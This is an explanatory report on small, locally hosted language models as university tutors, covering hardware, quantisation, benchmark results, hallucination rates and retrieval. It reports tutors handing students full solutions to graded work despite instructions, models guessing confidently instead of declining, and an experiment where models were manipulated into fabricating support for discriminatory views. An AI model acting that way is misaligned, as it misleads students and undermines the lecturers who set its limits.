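# Accuracy and safety of small, locally hosted language models as university tutors

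## What a locally hosted tutor is and what can go wrong

A locally hosted tutor is a chat program that answers students' questions with a language model running on the university's own machines or the student's device, so messages need not go to an outside company. The model is usually small, with up to about 17 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A model of that size can run on a consumer graphics card or something weaker, though the best gaming cards can also run models about twice as large. Definitions of a small model vary. Ghorbani and Fattahi (2025), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, set the upper limit at around 3 billion parameters, and sometimes 7 billion, because they have smartphones in mind. Reed, in *Small Language Models (SLMs)*, sets it at one billion.

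### One question, from message to log

Suppose a student in an introductory statistics course uses a web page or an app to ask a tutor program why the formula for the sample variance divides by n − 1 and not by n. The program sends the model the question along with standing instructions that the lecturer or the developer wrote (help with this course, give hints, do not solve graded exercises). It also sends the conversation so far, because the model keeps nothing from one exchange to the next.

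Many tutors also add course text to the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or retrieval for short. Before the course starts, the program splits the lecture notes into passages and computes a list of numbers representing each passage's meaning. It later computes a similar list for the student's question, finds the few passages with the closest lists, and gives them to the model with the question. This search can return the wrong passage. For a question about sample variance, for example, it might return the page on population variance, where dividing by n is correct, with nothing to indicate that the page doesn't apply.

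The model then splits all this text into tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. In Ghorbani and Fattahi's example, "machine learning" may become one token or two. The model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The program picks a likely token, appends it and repeats the process on the longer text, without checking any of it against a textbook. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 empirical studies of language models in education, describes predicting the next token as the core objective of such models.

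Many recent small models write out long working before the answer, which the tutor can hide from the student. In its documentation for *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, a 7-billion-parameter model from September 2026, IFM advises allowing at least 32,768 tokens per answer and counts a response as failed if the working runs into the limit. On a slow laptop, students can wait a long time for even a short explanation.

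A content filter, which is a separate program or a second model, may check the student's message before the tutor receives it and the reply before the student sees it. It can block a text, replace it or flag it for a person to review. The tutoring program may also log the question, the retrieved passages, the answer and the time. Someone has to install the filter and decide to keep the log. The tutor runs without either, so their absence may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

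### The model as a file

A university that hosts a model locally downloads mostly one very large file of parameters, also called weights. If the model is open-weight, anyone may download, run and alter that file. The weights alone do not reveal what data the developer trained the model on. K2 Horizon is unusual because its release also includes the training data and the code, according to MBZUAI (2026), the university whose Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) built it.

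A model's file size determines which machines can run it. The memory needed, in gigabytes, is roughly the number of parameters in billions times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 16 bits, a common format for release, a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 GB. Quantisation rounds the parameters so that they can be stored in fewer bits, which reduces the same model to 7 GB at 8 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits, plus some working memory for the conversation. These small changes to the parameters may make the answers worse. Ghorbani and Fattahi put the memory of mainstream phones at 2 to 6 GB, which in practice limits phones to models of about 4 billion parameters.

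In fine-tuning, the university trains the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand dialogues in which a good tutor answers a question with a question. This changes the model's parameters, whereas retrieval changes only the text the model works from. Unlike retrieval, fine-tuning can weaken the model's safeguards, meaning its trained tendency to decline harmful requests and avoid harmful content.

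### On the device or on a campus server

With on-device hosting, the whole tutor runs on the student's laptop or phone, or on a single-board computer in a classroom, so it works without an internet connection. It also usually has no central log, no moderation and no reliable way to get updates. If a lecturer discovers that the tutor has been explaining p-values wrongly, nobody can find out which students read the explanation, and the corrected version reaches only those who install it. A student with some technical skill can also delete the instructions about hints or swap in another model.

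With a campus server, the model runs on the university's machines and students reach it over the network. The university can then keep a log, run a filter and replace the model overnight for everyone, but it has to set these up itself because the model download doesn't include them. Without a log or a filter, the lecturer can see no more of how students use the tutor than if it ran on their laptops, and the server still gathers the whole course's questions in one place.

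The University of California San Diego uses the server arrangement. Campus Technology's *Supporting Citizen Developers and AI Innovation at UC San Diego* (2026), an interview with Brett Pollak, the university's executive director of IT services, describes open-weight models running on the university's own cluster of graphics processors. A gateway manages requests and supports different models for different uses. The assistants on this system help with administration more than with coursework. One plans students' classes using data from the student information system. A course tutor could run on the same system, and the class planner shows how soon such a system comes to handle student records as well as homework questions.

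### Why universities host locally

Privacy is the clearest advantage of local hosting over a company's service. Students' questions to a tutor reveal what they have failed to understand, and sometimes an illness or a family crisis. A university that hosts the tutor itself does not have to rely on a company's promises about what the company stores, but it still has its own legal duties.

It is less certain that hosting a model locally saves money. Reed, relaying an article from the magazine *EdTech*, presents small models as a way to cut cost and complexity. The university doesn't pay an outside company for each answer, but it has to buy hardware and pay staff, and a graphics card costs the same when few students are using it as it does in exam week.

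Weak connectivity is a stronger reason to host a tutor locally in some places than in others. According to UNESCO figures cited by Ghorbani and Fattahi, over 80% of students in sub-Saharan Africa lack internet access and about 89% lack a computer at home. Most of them could not use a tutor that needs a constant connection, but they might be able to use one that runs offline on a phone. The phone would still need charging, though, and the same article reports that about 80% of secondary schools in Africa have no electricity.

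Local hosting also gives the university control over when the model changes. An outside provider can alter or retire a model in the middle of a semester, while a downloaded model stays as it was when the lecturer tested it. UC San Diego gives a related reason, which is that it wants to depend less on any single vendor. But a downloaded model also keeps its faults until someone at the university replaces it.

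### Five kinds of failure

False statements are the problem most closely tied to model size. Exposure of student data depends mostly on where the tutor runs and who can read its records. Any AI tutor can give away answers, produce inappropriate content or mishandle a student's distress, though a small model or a local installation without added safeguards may make these problems worse.

*False statements.* A tutor might wrongly tell a statistics student that the central limit theorem holds only if the data are normally distributed. This is usually called a hallucination, meaning a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. Delikoura and colleagues warn that students mistake fluent answers for reliable ones, and a beginner has little besides fluency to judge an answer by.

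Smaller models store fewer facts. In *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that two open-weight models with around 30 billion parameters matched versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 overall but trailed them widely on factual knowledge, and that longer reasoning could not close the gap. Missing knowledge need not lead to false answers, however. MiniCPM5-2B, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that Artificial Analysis (2026) tested in September, answered only 8% of the questions on a hard knowledge test correctly, half the share of a 9-billion-parameter model, but it mostly declined to answer where larger models guessed. This suggests that whether a model guesses depends a good deal on its training. That matters for a tutor because "I don't know, ask in the tutorial" is an acceptable reply.

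*Answer disclosure.* A student pastes in question 3 of this week's graded problem set, and the tutor replies with a complete proof that the student was meant to work out. This happens because developers train chat models to follow the user's instructions, and the user wants the answer. Larger models do this too, and their proofs are more likely to be correct, which makes the failure easy to miss. A grader who looks only at correctness will score the reply as a success, and so will a model judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) if its instructions mention only correctness. A test made of single questions can also miss the failure, because a tutor may refuse twice and then give the answer at the third request. Catching that requires a multi-turn test, which uses whole conversations.

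*Inappropriate content.* If a student in a history of psychology course asks about early intelligence testing, the tutor might present eugenic claims as established findings. Delikoura and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers manipulated several models, including GPT-4, Gemini and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, into fabricating scientific-sounding support for discriminatory views. Newer models have replaced these, but the result shows that size alone gave no protection. Local hosting adds to the risk because a downloaded model has only the safeguards from its training. A company that sells access to a chatbot can put filters and monitoring around the model, but a university that hosts its own must supply these itself.

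A tutor can mishandle a student's distress. For example, a student might ask for help with a regression exercise and add that nothing will matter after this exam, and the tutor might respond only by explaining residuals. Delikoura and colleagues state that language models cannot interpret psychological nuance, but they say so in passing and about models up to 2025, so the remark does not settle how current models behave. Small models may well miss faint signals more often, but the harder question for a local tutor is who finds out. Nobody at the university sees the message if the tutor runs on the student's own laptop. On a campus server somebody can, provided that a filter flags the message and a person is there to read the flag.

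*Exposure of student data.* With local hosting, the privacy of student conversations depends on the university's own security instead of an outside company's, which may be better or worse. For example, a teaching assistant might export the tutor's log to study common mistakes and end up with a spreadsheet that shows by name who wrote about a failed course and a new medication. De-identification, the removal of names and other identifying details, would help prevent this. It matters even more before fine-tuning. Delikoura and colleagues note that models can memorise personal details from their training data and reproduce them in reply to certain prompts. A university that trains its tutor on last year's conversations could therefore reveal those students' details to current students.

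### What small open-weight models can do in late 2026

Much of the research on small models as tutors tested models from 2023 to 2025, and small models have changed a great deal since. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI published a table showing how fast they had improved on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, scored 26%, about what blind guessing would give. A model of the same size that DeepSeek released in May 2025 scored 61%.

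By IFM's own figures, the 7-billion-parameter K2 Horizon solves 73.3% of the problems from a February 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 63% to 67% for three rivals with 8 to 12 billion parameters. It should seldom fail at routine first-year calculus exercises. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* scores it at 263 on a scale that combines many tests, above the 254 of Gemma 4 31B, a Google model from spring 2026 that is more than four times its size.

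Universities that host locally can also consider a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on December 4, 2026. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for local deployment. It has 35 billion parameters, about twice the limit for a small model, but uses only 3 billion of them for each token, which reduces computing time but not memory use. *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that the model can run in 18 GB, which works out to about four bits per parameter.

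Small models still score far below the strongest ones. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 25, the highest of any model under 150 billion parameters, and MiniCPM5-2B scores 15. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which already has a successor, scores 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The gap is wider on long documents. In a test that asks for answers drawn from professional PDFs and gives credit only if every required point is included, MiniCPM5-2B passes 1% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra passes 33.2%, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. A tutor that works from two retrieved paragraphs of lecture notes has a much easier task.

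These scores are at best a rough guide to tutoring, because the index does not measure a model's patience with a confused student. It gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general tasks, nearly all in English, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

The lag looks shorter when measured in time. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models for a single gaming graphics card matched the strongest models of 6 to 12 months earlier. This fits with the models that matched GPT-5 in April 2026, eight months after its release. Epoch AI later estimated that open-weight models of any size, most of them far too big for a laptop, have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. But it also cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. *How far behind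 are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, suggests the same for open models in general, which trailed by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on tests with unpublished questions.

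## Choosing a model and a machine to run it

A university has to choose a model and a computer together, because models with more knowledge usually need more memory and answer more slowly. *Benchmarking Local Language Models for Social Robots using Edge Devices* (Lamouille, Zorec and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct comparison for tutoring. In it, researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia tested 25 open-weight models for a small robot that helps students study.

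### Twenty-five models on a Raspberry Pi

The main test machine was a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer with 8 GB of memory that costs less than €100. The models had between 270 million and 8 billion parameters, dated from 2023 to 2025, and mostly ran at about 4 bits per parameter.

Each model answered ten questions once. Six were about gravity. For example, the models had to explain it to a beginner, correct a common myth about it, and explain in bullet points why planes can fly. The other four asked whether 10 degrees calls for a big jacket, how to write a master's thesis, about the pros and cons of nuclear energy, and where someone struggling with C++ programming should start. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 10. Its instructions listed eight criteria, including clarity, accuracy, structure and the use of examples.

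The researchers measured knowledge with 1,050 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. The questions covered six of its 57 subjects: formal logic, global facts, college computer science, college mathematics, marketing and high school macroeconomics. Random guessing would average 25%, and experts in the subjects average about 89%.

The models produced 0.6 to 8.7 tokens per second on the Raspberry Pi 4. They scored 19.0% to 57.2% on the MMLU questions and 5.4 to 8.5 for teaching. No model came first on all three measures. The table lists seven of the models and how long each would take to produce a 150-token answer (about 110 words) at its measured speed.

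| Model | Parameters | Tokens per second | Seconds for 150 tokens | MMLU subset (%) | Teaching (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 0.27B | 0.27B | 8.7 | 17 | 20.2 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6B | 5.7 | 26 | 42.3 | 7.1 |
| Gemma3 1B | 1B | 3.9 | 38 | 24.0 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7B | 2.5 | 60 | 57.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3B | 1.5 | 100 | 23.9 | 7.7 |
| Granite4 Tiny Hybrid | 7B | 2.5 | 60 | 54.6 | 7.8 |
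| Mistral 7B | 7B | 0.64 | 234 | 49.4 | 8.0 |

### A good explainer with little knowledge

Google's Gemma3 1B had the best teaching score of all 25 models, but its MMLU score was no better than guessing. Both can be true because the ten teaching questions required little knowledge. For example, so many books and websites explain gravity that even a very small model can produce a decent explanation. Accuracy was also only one of the eight criteria. If they all counted equally, an answer that scored 2 for accuracy and 10 for everything else would still average 9.

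Gemma3 1B's long answers may also have raised its score. *Benchmarking and Deploying Local Language Models for Social Educational Robots* (Lamouille, 2025), the master's thesis behind the benchmark, found that it wrote the longest answers of the models under 2 billion parameters, and model judges are known to favor longer answers. The comparison with larger models is also uneven, because models above 1.4 billion parameters were instructed to act as a teaching assistant, while smaller ones received only the question. Still, five human raters also ranked Gemma3 1B first among four models, so it probably does explain things well.

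That makes it risky for students. Suppose a student asks why planes can fly, and the tutor replies in clear, friendly bullet points that the air above the wing must speed up to rejoin the air below. This is a popular myth, since nothing forces the two streams to meet again. A physics lecturer would notice the error, but a beginner would probably copy it into their notes, though they might have checked a clumsier answer.

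Errors are also likely to come later in the course. A student who tries the tutor in the first week asks about introductory topics, where a small model does best, and learns to trust it. By the eighth week the questions are harder, but the answers sound just as confident. Lamouille and colleagues acknowledge that models performing near the level of guessing may give incorrect explanations. In their proposed design, Gemma3 1B mostly rewords stored answers, with relevant course text supplied, and a 7-billion-parameter model handles unfamiliar questions.

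### Checking the knowledge scores

One of the 25 models, Nemotron-mini, scored 0.0% on the MMLU questions because it didn't answer in the required format. Random guessing would score about 25%. The researchers left Nemotron-mini out of their summary statistics, but format errors could also have lowered the scores of the models they kept.

One way to check is to look at the scores that developers report. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives MMLU scores for the Gemma models. NVIDIA's *Model Information* reproduces Meta's scores for Llama 3.2. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which develops the Falcon models, lists scores for its own and competing models in *Falcon H1 1.5B Instruct* and *Falcon H1 3B Instruct*.

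| Model | MMLU subset in Tartu (%) | MMLU according to the developer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.0 | 49.3 |
| Falcon3 1B | 21.8 | 46.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.9 | 63.4 |
| Gemma3 1B | 24.0 | 38.8 |
| Falcon3 3B | 30.1 | 56.8 |
| Gemma3 4B | 51.0 | 58.1 |

Some of these gaps are far too large to come from the choice of subjects alone. Qwen3 1.7B scored 57.2% in Tartu and 57.0% in TII's test, so the six subjects can't be much harder than the full set for every model. Quantisation doesn't explain the gaps either, because Llama 3.2 1B ran at 8 bits, which usually reduces accuracy very little. Llama's 19.0% is also too low to be the result of guessing. Guessing would score 25% on average, and over 1,050 questions chance typically moves that score by about 1.3 points, less than a quarter of the 6-point difference.

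The most likely cause is that many answers were in a format the scoring program couldn't read. Lamouille attributes most of the low scores among small models to the test's complicated prompt. In the thesis, reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, also scored 0% at first because they didn't reply with a single letter. They scored normally once the program ignored the working.

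A near-chance score on this benchmark can mean that a model lacks knowledge, can't follow the answer format, or both, so a lecturer should retest such a model before rejecting it. Trouble with the format still matters, because a tutor has to follow instructions about hints and graded work.

The developer's score for Gemma3 1B, 38.8%, is better than the Tartu score but still poor. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, its score is the share it knows plus a quarter of the remainder. On that assumption, Gemma3 1B knows about 18% of the answers, compared with about 43% for Qwen3 1.7B. Gemma3 1B also answered only 2.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions without answer options. The Tartu score probably understates what Gemma3 1B knows, but its fluent mistakes are still a concern.

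Average scores also hide large differences between subjects. Mistral 7B scored 81% on marketing but 24% on college mathematics, so its overall score of 49.4% would badly mislead a mathematics lecturer. Even Qwen3 1.7B, the best model overall, scored only 40% on college mathematics and 34% on global facts.

The language of teaching also matters. In Meta's tests, Llama 3.2 3B scored 63.4% in English, 55.1% in Spanish and 43.3% in Hindi, so a university that teaches in Hindi would learn little from the English score.

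### How much memory a model needs

The formula in the previous section gives 3.5 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, but actual files are somewhat larger. Mistral 7B took 4.4 GB in Tartu and Granite4 Tiny Hybrid took 4.2 GB.

Part of the difference comes from the file format. Many local tutors use llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, or Ollama, an application that makes downloading and running models easier. Both commonly use the Q4_K_M format, which stores small groups of parameters as 4-bit numbers, along with scaling factors to convert them back to approximate values. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) reports that the format actually uses about 4.5 bits per parameter, or 3.9 GB for exactly 7 billion parameters.

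The computer also needs memory for the conversation. The program stores intermediate results for every token so far in the KV cache to avoid repeating calculations. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 takes 2.6 GB at 4 bits, but 7.3 GB with a conversation of 32,768 tokens. On an 8 GB laptop, that would leave less than 1 GB for the operating system and browser, so a tutor running on one should limit the length of conversations.

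On a campus server, the number of students using the tutor at once can matter as much as the size of the model, because students can share one copy of the parameters but each active conversation needs its own cache. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 takes 6.6 GB at 4 bits, and a full 32,768-token conversation adds 14.9 GB, so a graphics card with 24 GB could hold only one such conversation. If the cache shrinks roughly in proportion to length, the same card could hold about nine conversations of 4,096 tokens.

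When the tutor runs on students' own computers, one model may not suit them all. A Ugandan system, covered in "Piloting and supervising the tutor", picks a model to fit each computer. Two students on the same course may then get tutors with different amounts of knowledge, so each model needs its own test.

### How long students wait

Gemma3 0.27B generates 8.7 tokens per second, so a 150-token answer takes about 17 seconds, but it had one of the lowest teaching scores. At 2.5 tokens per second, the same answer takes 60 seconds. Mistral 7B generates 0.64 tokens per second and takes 234 seconds, or almost four minutes. Few students would wait that long for one paragraph.

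IBM's Granite4 Tiny Hybrid has about as many parameters as Mistral 7B but is almost four times as fast. Like Qwen4-35B-A3B, it uses only some of its parameters for each token (about 1 billion of the 7 billion), an approach called mixture of experts.

Better hardware makes a much larger difference. On the newer Raspberry Pi 5, Granite4 Tiny Hybrid produced 6.4 tokens per second, so 150 tokens would take about 23 seconds. Lamouille found that a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4060 graphics card finished answers about 25 times as fast as the Raspberry Pi 4, so the 60-second answer would take two or three seconds.

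The Tartu speeds are too favourable for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 because the timer started only after the model had finished its hidden working. If Qwen3 1.7B wrote 1,000 tokens of working at 2.5 tokens per second, the student would wait almost seven minutes for the first word of the answer. IFM's advice to allow 32,768 tokens for K2 Horizon 7B is unworkable on such a machine. At Mistral 7B's speed, an answer that used the full allowance would take 14 hours.

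Real use would be slower than the benchmark for other reasons too. The test questions were a sentence long, whereas a tutor with retrieval has to process several paragraphs of notes before it starts to answer. If five students share one board and each answer takes a minute, the last student waits five minutes. The Raspberry Pi 4 also slows down when it gets hot. Lamouille let it cool to 60 °C between models, which took about 15 minutes each time, and a board in a busy classroom wouldn't have that time to cool.

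The benchmark's energy figures, which range from 0.23 to 3.35 tokens per joule, are useful mainly for ranking the models. Granite4 Tiny Hybrid gets 0.90 tokens per joule, and dividing its speed by that figure gives a power draw of 2.8 watts. But the researchers assumed that an idle board draws 3 watts (0.6 amperes at 5 volts) and a fully loaded one 15. A board can't use less power while generating text than while idle, so the true consumption is probably several times higher. The figure is possibly too low because the voltage readings came from the processor core, which runs at about 1 volt, instead of the 5-volt supply. Anyone planning to run a tutor from a battery or a solar panel should measure consumption at the plug.

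### What quantisation costs in accuracy

Quantisation to 8 bits usually reduces accuracy only slightly. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that 8-bit models mostly stayed within 2.5% of their original accuracy. At 4 bits, accuracy depended more on the quantisation method and the task, and smaller models tended to lose more.

IFM's technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), provides the newest evidence on a single family of models. Q4_K_M compression lowered the average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following by 5.3 points for the 0.9-billion-parameter model, 6.9 for the 3.7-billion and 2.1 for the 7-billion. The 32-billion-parameter model lost nothing. With slightly more bits, the 7-billion-parameter model stayed within 0.4 points of the original, and the two smallest lost between 0.9 and 3.3. This is a problem for phones and cheap boards, because the models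 small enough to run on them lose the most points when compressed.

Compressing a larger model is still often better than running a smaller one at full precision. In Tartu, the 1-billion-parameter Granite4 at 16 bits took 3.3 GB and scored 47.7% on the MMLU questions, while the 3-billion-parameter version at 4 bits took 2.1 GB and scored 54.3%. The larger model was also faster, at 1.4 tokens per second compared with 0.89, though its teaching score was a point lower.

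Accuracy losses grow quickly below 4 bits. Kurt tested Llama 3.1 8B in 13 compressed formats. Its MMLU score was 63.5% at 16 bits, 62.4% in Q4_K_M and 59.3% in the smallest 3-bit format. On GSM8K, a test of multi-step school mathematics problems, the same 3-bit format cut the score from 77.6% to 68.3%. A student working through calculations would see more mistakes, though one who got help only with definitions might not notice the compression.

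Other methods do worse with the same number of bits. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a Llama model with a similar starting score lost 20.5 points on MMLU at 3 bits. At 4 bits, one method raised its score by 1.7 points and another lowered it by 4.6. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that performance at 3 bits fell more on tasks requiring knowledge and reasoning than on common-sense tasks. At 2 bits, all the Qwen3 models it compared, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, degraded severely.

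Heavy compression can also leave a model unable to define a word that it can still use in a fluent sentence. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested 27 quantised models on defining 429 rare English words and, separately, writing sentences with them. At about 2.6 bits, every model under 2 billion parameters gave 20% to 67% fewer correct definitions than before compression. A 1-billion-parameter Granite model had correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. After compression, it labelled the word a probable misspelling but still wrote a fluent sentence about taking a dirge through Europe.

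Technical terms are often rare words, so a heavily compressed tutor might use a term like heteroscedasticity fluently without being able to explain it. Most models above roughly 3 billion parameters could still define technical terms even at 2.6 bits per weight, and Q4_K_M compression did no clear harm to any model of 1 billion parameters or more. But defining terms is an easier test than the reasoning tasks on which other studies found larger losses.

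Singh and colleagues also found that two compressed versions of the same model, from different providers, could behave differently. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, was a poor indicator of the damage. It worsened by about the same amount in two models, but one lost 3.6% of its definitions and the other lost 43.6%. A lecturer should therefore test the exact file that students will use. Some developers reduce the damage by briefly training the model with the rounding in place, as Google did for Gemma 3. Quantisation can also affect safeguards (see "Training the model to teach, and checking its safeguards afterwards").

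### What newer small models know

Small models improved quickly on multiple-choice knowledge tests during 2025. TII reports that its Falcon-H1 1.5B scored 62.0% on MMLU, compared with 46.1% for the older Falcon3 1B, which is about the same size despite its name. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question, they scored 37.8% and 18.5%. TII also reports a score of 68.3% on MMLU for the 3-billion-parameter Falcon-H1. The Tartu results are therefore a poor guide to the best model available in late 2026, but they still show that a model can do well on knowledge, speed or style without doing well on the others.

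Recalling facts without answer options remains much harder. The Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters solved 75.6% of the competition problems in MATH but answered only 4.0% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. The 27-billion-parameter version did better on both, with 89.0% and 10.0%, but even the small one was useful for mathematics. MiniCPM5-2B scored 8% on Artificial Analysis' hard knowledge test, which suggests that small models still had this weakness in September 2026.

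A small model is therefore a more reasonable choice for a calculus course than for a history course, where answers depend on names, dates and sources. Calculus students can also check many answers themselves, for example by differentiating an integral.

### A selection procedure

The university should start with the machine's memory. After subtracting what the operating system and the expected conversations will use, the university can list the models that fit in the remainder at 4 bits or more. For models under about 4 billion parameters, 5 or 8 bits are worth the extra memory if the machine has it.

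The lecturer then writes about 100 questions from the course, with correct answers, in the language the course is taught in. Open questions are better than multiple-choice ones because a model can rarely guess the answer. Before seeing any results, the lecturer decides what share of the questions a model must answer correctly. No study establishes what this share should be, but it should be higher where students can't easily check an answer. The lecturer should count "I don't know" separately from a false answer.

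The university should run this test on each model using the exact model file and instructions that students will use. Someone should read the answers marked wrong, in case any failed only because of their format. With 100 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a model that barely passes should be tested on more questions. The university should reject any model that clearly fails, even if it explains things well. If none passes, the university can use a larger machine, or add retrieval and repeat the test with the course text that the tutor retrieves.

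It makes sense to compare speed only among models that know enough to tutor the subject. Speed should be measured from the moment the student sends the question to the last word of the answer, including any hidden reasoning. The test should run long enough for the machine to heat up, with as many simultaneous users as are expected on the course. Teaching style is the last thing to compare, among the models that also answer quickly enough.

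Requiring at least 50% on the MMLU questions would leave six of the 25 Tartu models and exclude Gemma3 1B. Of the six, Granite4 Tiny Hybrid would be the natural choice for the Raspberry Pi 4. It ties with Qwen3 1.7B for the highest speed, its speed figure doesn't leave out any hidden working, and its teaching score of 7.8 is close to the group's best, 8.0. Llama 3.2 3B would be excluded because it scored 23.9%, but Meta reports 63.4%, so a lecturer interested in that model should rerun the test before ruling it out.

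## Tying answers to course material

A small model that fails a lecturer's test of course knowledge may pass it when the program retrieves the right page of the lecture notes for it. How much retrieval helps depends on the model, the notes and the search that finds the page, and an answer can still read well when any of these fails.

### Why models guess

A language model produces true and false statements by the same process, generating likely next tokens. If a date was rare in the training text, an invented one can be just as likely. The year someone proved a minor theorem, or the notation one lecturer prefers, may appear on very few pages or none.

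Small models can store fewer rare facts. A model with 4 billion parameters has about a hundredth of the storage of one with 400 billion, and most of it holds what appears very often in the training text, such as grammar, stock phrases and well-known facts.

The way developers grade models probably helps explain why a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. On a test that counts only correct answers, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so developers who train and select models on such tests encourage guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, argue that benchmarks should also measure whether a model holds back when it lacks the knowledge. Their test, which Artificial Analysis (2025) launched with 6,000 questions from fields such as law,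 health and engineering, gives one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining to answer. Under that rule, guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

### How often models guess

The firm also reports each model's hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. The rate shows how often the model guesses when it lacks the correct answer.

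Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The firm reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort. The rate can also change considerably between a developer's successive models. In September, for example, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for its predecessor.

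The available figures for small open-weight models come from the first version of the test, which was somewhat easier, so they are only roughly comparable. *Qwen3.5 small models* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives scores for two Alibaba models. Artificial Analysis (2026) had tested a much larger model from the same family a few weeks earlier, and it added MiniCPM5-2B in September. The table shows their scores as answers per 100 questions.

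| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8 | 20 | 72 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 13 | 70 | 17 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15 | 70 | 15 | 82 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 30 | 62 | 8 | 88 |

The 397-billion-parameter model answers twice as many questions correctly as the 9-billion one, but it is at least as likely to guess when it lacks the answer. A university that moves to a larger model should therefore expect more correct answers, though it can't assume that the model will be better at declining to answer instead of guessing.

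MiniCPM5-2B has a much lower rate, 22%, but it attempted only 29 of every 100 questions and got about 20 of those 29 wrong. A student who receives an answer from it to a question this hard will usually receive a false one. The 1-billion-parameter MiniCPM5-1B declines nearly every question, which gave it a rate of 1%, the lowest of any model in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* rankings in September. Other models of that size mostly guess. Qwen3.5 0.8B scored −89 in Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). Since the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it must have answered at least 89% of the questions wrongly.

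Questions in an introductory course are easier than those in this test, so a tutor's error rate should be much lower. The figures show what a small model tends to do when a question is at the limit of its knowledge, and a student cannot tell when that is the case.

### Retrieval, step by step

Three papers cover tutoring systems that use retrieval. *Quantitative Evaluation of Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang and Lawrence, 2025) reports tests of small and large models on questions from four computing courses at the University of British Columbia. *Small Language Models for Curriculum-based Guidance* (Katharakis, Rossi and Mukkamala, 2025) describes teaching assistants built for a graduate course in statistics and linear algebra at a Scandinavian university. *Towards an Efficient, Customizable, and Accessible AI Tutor* (Hevia, Arredondo and Kumar, 2025)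 describes an offline biology tutor built from three open textbooks.

Suppose a student asks, "Do I need equal variances for the t-test?" According to the course notes, the standard version assumes equal variances, but Welch's version doesn't.

**Splitting the material.** Hevia and colleagues cut their textbooks into passages of 300 tokens, a little over 200 words. Wang and Lawrence cut by page and then every 1,000 characters, with an overlap of 20 characters. That is only about three words, so a cut can easily leave "the t-test is valid" in one passage and "only if the variances are equal" in the next. Slides are also difficult because much of their content is in formulas and pictures. Katharakis and colleagues had GPT-4o mini describe every image on their 726 slides and inserted the descriptions into the text. If a description misreads a graph, the tutor will repeat the mistake to everyone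 who asks about the graph. A lecturer can find many of these faults by reading twenty passages as plain text before the course begins.

**Embedding.** A separate model, usually much smaller than the tutor, computes each passage's list of numbers, called an embedding. Embeddings capture topic better than logic. "This test requires equal variances" and "this test does not require equal variances" share nearly all their words and will probably get similar embeddings. An abbreviation that only this lecturer uses may get an embedding that doesn't capture its meaning. Both the Canadian and the Scandinavian system used OpenAI's embedding model, so a supposedly local tutor can still depend on an outside service (see "Protecting student data and meeting legal duties").

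**Matching.** The usual way to compare the question's embedding with a passage's is cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers *a* and *b*, it multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

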